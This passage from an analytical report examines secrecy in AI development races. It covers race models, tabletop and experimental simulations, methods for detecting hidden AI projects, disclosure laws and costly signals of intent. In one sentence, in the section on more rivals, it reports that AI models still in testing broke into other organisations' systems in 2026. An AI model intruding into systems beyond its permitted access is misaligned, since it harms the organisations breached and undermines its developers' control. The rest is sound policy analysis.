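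In a less decisive race, luck gives a weak and careless state a better chance of beating a strong one, which makes private information more dangerous. Luck also makes cutting safety less useful, and states that know the race is close quickly respond by taking more care. At the settings Emery-Xu and colleagues use for their main comparison, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once decisiveness passes 6.

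Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI research, so we can't say whether it is above or below 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when researchers don't know what will work and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. If AI improves mainly because developers buy more computing power, the race may already be fairly decisive, and openness between close rivals could be dangerous. If the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, openness is probably safer.

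Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American programme. The launch showed how far the Soviets had got, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case of public information making close rivals race. They count the missile gap as a case of private information causing a dangerous race between states that were far apart, because the Americans wrongly believed they were behind. They chose these and only two other cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. In a plain-language summary, they also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

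### More rivals, unknown aims and dangerous tests

The model has only two states, and each knows that the other is racing. AI has more competitors, and some might be hidden. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams increase the danger when every team knows everyone's capability, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal, because a weak and careless team is then less likely to win. Neither model includes a competitor that the others don't know about. A developer that suspected it had a hidden rival might act as if a strong one were close behind, even if the developer was far ahead.

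In the model, the states also know how much each would lose if the other won. In practice, that loss depends on what the winner would do with its victory, which a rival with hidden aims conceals. For two equal states in a race with a decisiveness of 10, safety settles at 0.2 if enmity is 1, and at 0.4 if it is 0.5. At an enmity of 0.2, neither state cuts safety. A state can therefore make the race safer by convincing its rival that it would share the benefits, even if it does not intend to. The rival may avoid an accident but end up under the winner's control.

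The basic model also assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less. The extended model seems closer to how AI companies work, since the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 belonged to companies that had not won the race and were still testing them.

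### When one side lies

These models assume that public information is always true and that states can't spy, lie or choose what to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. Their equations can still give a rough idea of what a lie might do if the rival believed it completely.

Consider again the two equal states in a race with a decisiveness of 10 and an enmity of 1. If both know the truth, the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose one state pretends to be hopelessly far behind, and the other believes it and takes every precaution. The liar does best with a safety of about 0.8, which gives it an 88% chance of winning. The deception lowers the chance of disaster to about 18%, because the deceived state no longer cuts corners.

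A state that exaggerates its capability can make the race more dangerous. Suppose one state's capability is 1.2 below its rival's. If both know this, the leader takes every precaution, and the chance of disaster is about 4%. If the weaker state convinces the leader that they are level, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and almost certainly wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Within the model, the weaker state gains nothing by exaggerating, so it would need some other reason, such as impressing investors or winning a concession. AI developers have both reasons.

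The first example gives little reason to hide. It counts only accidents, so a hidden leader who wins safely and then takes control of its rival counts as a success. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival uncovers the lie and takes preventive action. A rival that knows how often developers misrepresent their progress may also stop believing anything they disclose. Each side's progress would then effectively be private information again, even if one of them were telling the truth.

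Even honest disclosure might not establish what each side's AI can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same test results and each conclude that it was ahead.

### Secret moves in simulated races

Players in simulation games can hide and deceive in ways these equations don't allow. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported on 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies. Each turn, every team chose its policies and divided its research effort without knowing the others' choices. A team could keep either choice secret, in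 which case the person running the game worked out the result privately.

In most games, players acted underhandedly in private while publicly criticising other teams for the same behaviour. They often spied on rivals' research, and stealing AI secrets could change the balance between the teams in the final turn. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement.

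Players representing states could build up cyber power privately, but everyone could see them build up conventional forces. The conventional build-up seemed less destabilising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is its visibility, though players also seemed to think that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one.

The games are weak evidence about how much harm secrecy does. No version was played without secret moves for comparison, and the rules encouraged some of the deception. After an agreement, for example, the person running the game might ask each team privately whether it wished to cheat. The three people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. More worryingly, no team ever delayed the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the person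 running the game offered this choice almost every time. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to, so ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain this. Secrecy doesn't fully explain it either, since a team could have chosen to delay regardless of what it knew about the others.

A later experiment had tighter controls but no secret moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up more than 300 people. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

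The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less reliable, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis included. If developers behave similarly, a false rumour that a rival is neglecting safety could lead a careful developer to do the same. But the players always knew what their opponent had done, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test the effects of secrecy or of a disaster that harms both sides.

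In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same game in groups of two to five. Models that could repeat the rules correctly sometimes failed to track the state of the race or calculate payoffs. Their choices also changed with how the game was presented, and adding players had no consistent effect. These results suggest that a government using such simulations to predict a rival's behaviour would learn more about the particular model than about the rival. Governments may be tempted to use them this way because they are cheap to run.

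### Are they in a race at all?

All these games reward whoever finishes first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) questions whether AI developers face such incentives. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. The cities are moving fast, but that is only wise if the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers. Developers may likewise be racing when even a selfish one would do better to slow down. Grace thinks this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing high risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

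The results of the two mathematical models depend partly on the assumption that a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In the example with a decisiveness of 10, suppose instead that a disaster is as bad as victory is good, so that it counts as −1 rather than 0. Cutting safety from 0.9 to 0.5 then reduces the payoff from 0.35 to roughly zero, so there is no longer any temptation to make that cut.

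Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, explore this possibility for two states. Each can pause or can race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains and how far apart the states are, there are four possible situations, and secrecy would probably matter differently in each:

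- If catastrophe is bad enough, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. A secret project would be against its owner's own interests.
- If winning matters more than catastrophe, both race, and openness alone won't stop them.
- If each would pause only if the other did, secrecy can cause a race that neither wants, because neither can see that the other has paused.
- If the leader prefers to pause but the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it, the weaker state has a strong reason to hide its work.

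*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and describes the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to improve safety therefore always loses, and both cut safety to the minimum. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI a more distant one. Some leaders may think this way. But the formula leaves out the harm a disaster would do, so it can't show that racing would still be sensible if a disaster were likely.

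*Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's interest, which supports the case for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap*. Even if both papers are right about the incentives, a race could still happen, because governments act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, the United States and China may be closest to the third situation Roussel and colleagues describe, in which secrecy does the most harm.

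Competitors may be able to avoid a race without complete openness. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The weaker side can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the bargain can hold without a court to enforce it or perfect monitoring. But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two competitors is neither too large nor too small. If the leader hides most of its progress, it is hard for the weaker side to know whether a bargain is possible.

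## How could outsiders detect a hidden AI project?

Competitors who want to bargain over AI need to know roughly what the other side is doing, and they can't rely on what it tells them. They have to look for unavoidable traces, and large AI projects leave many because they need chips, electricity, money and people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because large-scale development takes whole buildings of it. The computing needed to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

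Most of these traces show only that a project exists. Its chips and electricity also give outsiders a rough idea of its capability, because they limit how much computing it can do. The traces show almost nothing about the project's purpose, which outsiders usually learn from documents or from somebody who worked there.

### Following the chips

Only a few companies design and make the best AI chips, so outsiders could start looking for a hidden project in those companies' sales records. AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement called Plan A, in which the United States and China would locate almost all AI chips and let each other's auditors monitor them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC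 would lead investigators to many of the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also includes methods for finding and monitoring existing chips.

The 98.5% estimate assumes that both governments cooperate. American officials who enforce export controls on China lack that cooperation, and they have probably missed many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate would be about a third of the country's AI computing power.

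Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, started with court cases and press reports, which described the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. To account for unnoticed smuggling, it guessed that investigators and journalists had detected 25% of the total, with a range of 10–80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method produced an estimate of 530,000. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, came to about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates used some of the same reported cases.

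Even an exact count of smuggled chips wouldn't reveal a secret project, because the chips may have gone to hundreds of businesses that wanted good hardware. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one of the largest reported orders came from a maker of electrical appliances. Investigators also tend to discover smuggling late. Epoch notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a higher standard for verification methods, which should ideally give warning before a country gains any meaningful advantage.

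Better chip tracking might provide earlier warning. American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments they were already investigating, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chips report their own location, that states keep inventories of them, and that someone check whether owners have really scrapped their old ones.

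Purchase records can show who bought restricted chips as well as how many. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Both sums are tiny beside the $2.5 billion of diverted hardware alleged in one American indictment, so public records seem to capture only a small part of the trade.

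Military purchasing documents can also provide evidence of purpose. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show that the military is buying advanced American chips, as well as AI models trained on American hardware. Published documents are good evidence of what the military wants in general, but a state hiding a particular project would presumably not advertise for suppliers.

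### What satellite images show

Epoch AI also estimates the power, computing and cost of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. Cooling equipment is especially useful evidence because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that the building must remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company announcements are not reliable enough alone.

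Analysts can estimate the most computing a site could hold from the power it can support. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so a site that can cool 390 megawatts of equipment holds no more than about 300,000 H100s. The same power supports more computing as chips improve, because performance per watt grows by about 1.6 times a year. After two years, computing that once needed 130 megawatts would need only about 50. Some 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt site would attract less attention.

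Epoch knows its coverage is incomplete. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch says that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

Images of a data centre from above do not show what its computers are doing. The same building could be running a weather model, serving a chatbot to millions of users or training a superintelligent system. Knowing who owns the building may not help either, because AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. Epoch, quoted by 404 Media, admits that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it or how heavily.

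Satellite images are most useful for finding large, undeclared sites. They are of little use for detecting a hidden project run by a famous company in a publicly known data centre, which seems the easiest kind to hide.

### Money, hiring and silence

An auditor can check whether a company's spending makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The claim could be true, but it would be odd enough to justify a closer look. Accounts can show that a company spent money on computing, and perhaps that its sales don't explain all of that spending, but they can't show how good the resulting model is. A company can also forge documents, although this is harder when many employees could report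 it.

Job advertisements and staff movements are weaker clues. A company that suddenly hires 50 chip designers probably means to design chips, whatever it says in public. But a company that already employs thousands of researchers can start a project by reassigning some of them, and no outsider would notice.

Missing publications helped a Soviet physicist guess that America was building an atomic bomb, but the same method would work badly now. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed account of how it built GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed results on how computing and data affect a model's performance. Leading companies now keep most such information to themselves, so one more silent team hardly stands out. A stronger sign would be if researchers on one subject stopped publishing while their colleagues carried on. Even then, the researchers might have changed jobs, run out of results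 or started work on an ordinary product.

### People who know

An employee can reveal a project's existence, capability and purpose all at once. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited with building three well-known models: 287 for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a hidden project, such as those who build and maintain data centres.

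The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that at least one of them will report it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 76%. With 30 people, it is 14%. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people will know about it, so whistleblowing will become less reliable at a time when there is more to report. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers and maintenance staff. They also suggest that a rule could require AI workers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would be potential witnesses.

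Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. Baker and colleagues agree that such programmes are ready to use but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Better lie detection might help interviewers, but a government could easily abuse it.

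Intelligence services can combine human sources with intercepted messages and access to computer networks, so they too may learn what a project is for. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may be unable to publish its proof without exposing the source, and other countries have good reason to be sceptical after the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. That seems reasonable for detecting a Chinese or American project, but it wouldn't protect a third country from something both powers preferred to ignore.

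### What inspectors could check

To find out what a data centre computes, outsiders need the owner's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states can't reliably learn much about one another's computations without it. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four checks:

- The owner produced its declared models in the way it claims.
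- Those models have the properties it claims, such as failing a test of weapons knowledge.
- Declared work accounts for all the chips in known data centres.
- There are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

The third check compares how much computing a site can do with how much its owner reports. Suppose a site's chips can do 100 units of computing a month. The owner says that training took 60 units and serving customers took 30, and inspectors confirm both. The inspectors then need an explanation for the remaining 10 units, which might be idle time or something the owner left out.

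Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to gather this evidence. Chips could record their own work, devices on the cables could examine the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure quantities such as power use. Three more ways rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. In principle, each of the six could verify compliance alone, but it will probably remain possible to defeat the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for one family of hardware designs in 2024, and funders expected to give a further $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly the following year. Their paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

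Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
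| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The finding that outsiders could detect hidden data centres is stronger than it looks, because the analysis deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and secret military uses of AI. Detection still depends on governments doing the work.

Supporters of Plan A are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology to monitor licensed data centres could be ready in one to two years. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox puts the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, or $10–100 million for a $10 billion one. Governments could easily find the money if they took the danger seriously. The schedule is more doubtful, because nobody has tested such a system against a state determined to evade it, and the essay's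 author has recommended grants to organisations developing it.

### How large could a hidden project be?

If investigators could find 98.5% of the world's chips, the missing 1.5% would still provide a lot of computing power. Musk's xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch puts at about 3% of the world's stock. That implies a total of around 22 million, so the missing 1.5% would be about 330,000, or half of what xAI had. One project would be unlikely to control all of them, since some would be in small offices or missed because of bad records.

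AI Futures Project estimated how much AI computing power a competent Chinese project could acquire by diverting chips, starting a year before an agreement and facing competent American enforcement. According to a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* that quotes the result, the project could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it.

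In the same discussion, the median estimate of the project's computing power is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is more than twice Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025. For it to be only 1.4% of the world's computing power, the world total would have to have grown about fivefold, to more than 100 million H100-equivalents. A small percentage is therefore a poor guide to what the project could do.

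The threshold of *unambiguous* evidence also matters, because American officials might strongly suspect a project well before they could prove anything. The estimate doesn't show how small a project would have to be to avoid suspicion altogether. According to the post, people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, but this depends on how much progress comes from computing power. The post's author accepts that algorithms would spread to covert projects but says computing power would not. One reader asked what would stop a hidden team from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. If a better method could make up for a hundredfold shortage of chips, a project with 1% of the world's computing power might still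 become dangerous. The author also thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began when AI was already doing most AI research, so early monitoring would be worth more than later monitoring.

### How much does one alarm prove?

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a certain country has a hidden AI project. Their detection method raises an alarm for 80% of countries with a hidden project and 10% of countries without one. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a hidden project, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. The alarm would also go off in 95 of the other 950 cases. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a hidden project from 5% to about 30%.

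Suppose a second method, equally accurate and independent of the first, also raises an alarm. It would flag 32 of the 40 real cases and about 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, so the probability that a case flagged by both methods is real would be about 77%. That is strong enough to justify demanding an inspection but far too weak to justify an attack, because nearly one accusation in four would still be wrong.

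Investigators are also more likely to find a project the longer it runs. If three independent sources each have a 10% chance of finding it in any month, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27% in the first month (1 − 0.9³), 61% within three months and 85% within six. A project that needs only a few months to build a decisive lead could easily do so before anyone found it.

Both calculations are too optimistic because real sources are rarely independent. Two agencies may rely on the same defector. A harmless new data centre may look suspicious to satellite analysts and also show up in electricity records. Suppose that, among the cases that set off the first alarm, half of the harmless ones and 90% of the real ones also set off the second. Two alarms then raise the probability to only about 43%. If the second source simply repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%.

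Sources can also miss the same projects, because an owner who carefully hides one kind of evidence tends to hide the others too. Suppose half of hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and each source has an 18% chance per month of finding a careless project and a 2% chance of finding a careful one. The average is still 10%, but three sources would now find only about 64% of projects within six months, including 97% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones. Investigators who judged their methods by the projects that became public would overestimate how well those methods worked.

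### What the law requires

Laws can force companies to produce evidence that outsiders would otherwise have to look for. The main laws cover large developers and focus on safety, so they would reveal a hidden ambition only incidentally.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | A public safety framework, incident reports, and summaries for the state of catastrophic risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
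| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most powerful | Technical documents and, for the most powerful models, safety tests and incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026 |

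SB 53 is the most useful of these for detecting what a company does with unreleased models. A large developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also report the most serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models. But the company assesses itself, the summaries are confidential, and the law covers danger rather than how advanced the company's models are, so a developer could comply fully without the public learning how capable its internal model is.

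New York's law adds a second regulator with a shorter deadline, and Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315. These state laws may be changed or overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and companies and politicians have called for national rules to replace them.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the companies' duties under the act begin when they put a model on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered. The act also excludes systems used only for military or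 national security purposes.

The White House Accord could in principle reveal more, because an outside auditor might see internal models and plans for them. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its value will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and whether they can publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

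Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. US federal trade secrets law protects people who tell an official in confidence about a suspected violation of the law. An employee who reported that their company was hiding an enormous but lawful lead might have no protection under any of these laws.

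None of these rules would expose a government's secret military project. They also don't apply to a Chinese company that sells nothing in Europe or the United States.

### Why openness can be dangerous

A state might be willing to prove that it has no hidden project and still refuse to let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that states refuse because monitoring that reveals enough about their weapons to show they are keeping an agreement can also help a rival attack them or gain a military advantage. If reliable monitoring would reveal more than a state can safely disclose, the two sides reach no agreement, even though both would rather save the money they spend on arms. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in three episodes that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. These are Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between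 the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War.

Suppose a rival will accept an agreement only if inspections have at least a 70% chance of exposing a secret project. Such inspections would also show where the most important chips are and how the buildings get their power, which would raise the rival's chance of a successful attack from 20% to 50%. If the inspected state will tolerate no more than a 40% chance of a successful attack, the two states cannot reach an agreement. Inspection technology that reveals less could make one possible. For example, a device that reported only whether a computation broke the rules might keep the chance of a successful attack at 30%.

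AI companies may worry even more about theft than about attack. A thief can use a stolen model immediately, and inspectors who examine a model closely might learn how to copy it. Harack and colleagues propose reducing this risk with a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers can test a model without showing it to anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting only very large amounts of computing, which would exempt smaller businesses and most researchers.

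The threat of sabotage makes the trade-off harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends transparency into data centres, but a list of sites would also help anyone choosing targets. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A developer that improves its security against thieves may therefore alarm a foreign government that had relied on spying to monitor it.

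## How can outsiders tell sincere good intentions from feigned ones?

Inspectors who find a hidden AI project still have to work out what its owner wants it for. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In the early 1990s, journalists reported that Algeria had developed a reactor with Chinese help, but the US State Department had too little information to tell whether Algeria had decided to seek a weapon. In July 1972, the department had reported no evidence that India had decided to carry out a nuclear test, although India was already working towards the test it held two years later. *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015) describes both cases.

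The purpose of an AI project is probably even harder to judge than that of a reactor. A reactor has only a few uses, but the same AI model might be used to design medicines and to plan cyberattacks, and its owner may not yet have decided which matters more. The owner can promise to use it well, but an insincere owner can just as easily make the same promise. Outsiders need to look for actions that an insincere owner would refuse to take.

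### What a signal has to cost

Suppose an insincere developer values sole control of transformative AI at 1,000. Public support would raise its chance of getting that control by 5 percentage points, so it values that support at 50. A sincere developer, which wants support only for its research, values the support at 20. Either can win support by sending a costly signal.

| Cost of the signal | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain | Who sends it |
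|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for both | 10 | 40 | Both |
| 30 for both | −10 | 20 | Only the insincere |
| 60 for both | −40 | −10 | Neither |
| 10 for the sincere, 60 for the insincere | 10 | −10 | Only the sincere |

A signal separates the two developers only if the sincere one would gain more than it loses by sending it, and the insincere one would lose more than it gains. A large sacrifice alone isn't enough. If both would lose 30 by sending the signal, an audience that rewards sacrifice will support only the insincere developer, because that developer wants more from public support and will give up more to get it. Large donations and expensive safety laboratories could mislead people in this way.

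A signal can hurt an insincere developer more than a sincere one if it requires giving up some of the means of control. Suppose an outside body gets a veto over the developer's training runs, which cuts its chance of sole control by 6 percentage points. An insincere developer that values sole control at 1,000 loses 60, while a sincere one loses only 10 through delays. If the insincere developer valued control at 10,000, support would be worth 500 to it, but the veto would still deter it from feigning good intentions because it would lose 600. A fixed payment of 60 would no longer deter it.

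The veto also has to last. If the insincere developer thinks it has more than a one in six chance of removing the veto before it matters, the expected loss of control falls below 5 points, and the developer again gains by pretending.

### Four ways to pay

CSET's report *Decoding Intentions* (2023) classifies costly signals by when the sender pays and whether its later behaviour changes the cost.

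| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for how data centres use their chips |
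| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret; helping to develop standards |

The report applies these ideas to military AI, to the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and to companies' releases of large language models. Promoting democratic AI means building commitments to human rights and privacy into the technology. According to CSET, this sends a powerful message about American values, but it may unintentionally alienate partners who don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

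Companies' sacrifices are also hard to interpret. In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot, and OpenAI released ChatGPT before it. If Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up a race, it gave up a valuable lead for safety. But a company that was unsure of its product might have waited too, and few outsiders knew about the delay at the time. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about such sacrifices differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

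### Reassurance when the prize is decisive

Patell and Guest examine the hardest case, in which the United States expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince rivals that it won't use the advantage to destroy their sovereignty. In their model, the United States sends a signal and a rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gets the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

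Suppose war would cost the United States 30, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 30 in advance to prevent the war. An aggressive government would pay up to 130, since it would avoid the war and also gain the 100, so it would copy any sunk cost that a restrained government was willing to pay. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason.

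Tying hands can work without revealing which kind of government is in power. If a government would lose more than 100 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive one will keep it, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing what the government wants. This may be the most useful result for AI, because if constraints are strong enough, outsiders don't need to judge anyone's character.

A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may forgive a broken assurance, although Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that fear of public disapproval can make assurances credible. A state that no longer needed other countries might care little about their disapproval.

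Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if it broke its word. Money would be a poor deposit, because a country made rich by AI might not miss it. They suggest treasured historical artefacts as one alternative, since AI can't make more of them. An aggressive government might try to retake its property by force, but it would have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. They acknowledge that the US government is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

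More ordinary measures might still help, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, or requiring the president to consult Congress before using force. Suppose a rival would attack if it put its risk of being crushed above 20%. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would then get one, and an 80% chance that American leaders would exploit it. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 28%. If American reforms lowered the last figure to 50%, the risk would fall to 17.5%, and the rival would hold back despite its doubts. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could also lead rivals to think such weapons are coming.

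Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan depends partly on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. He also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure so that they could survive an attack. That might discourage a first strike, but China would find it hard to tell a hidden backup from a secret project, so the hiding could make American promises less reassuring.

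### Promises that a company can take back

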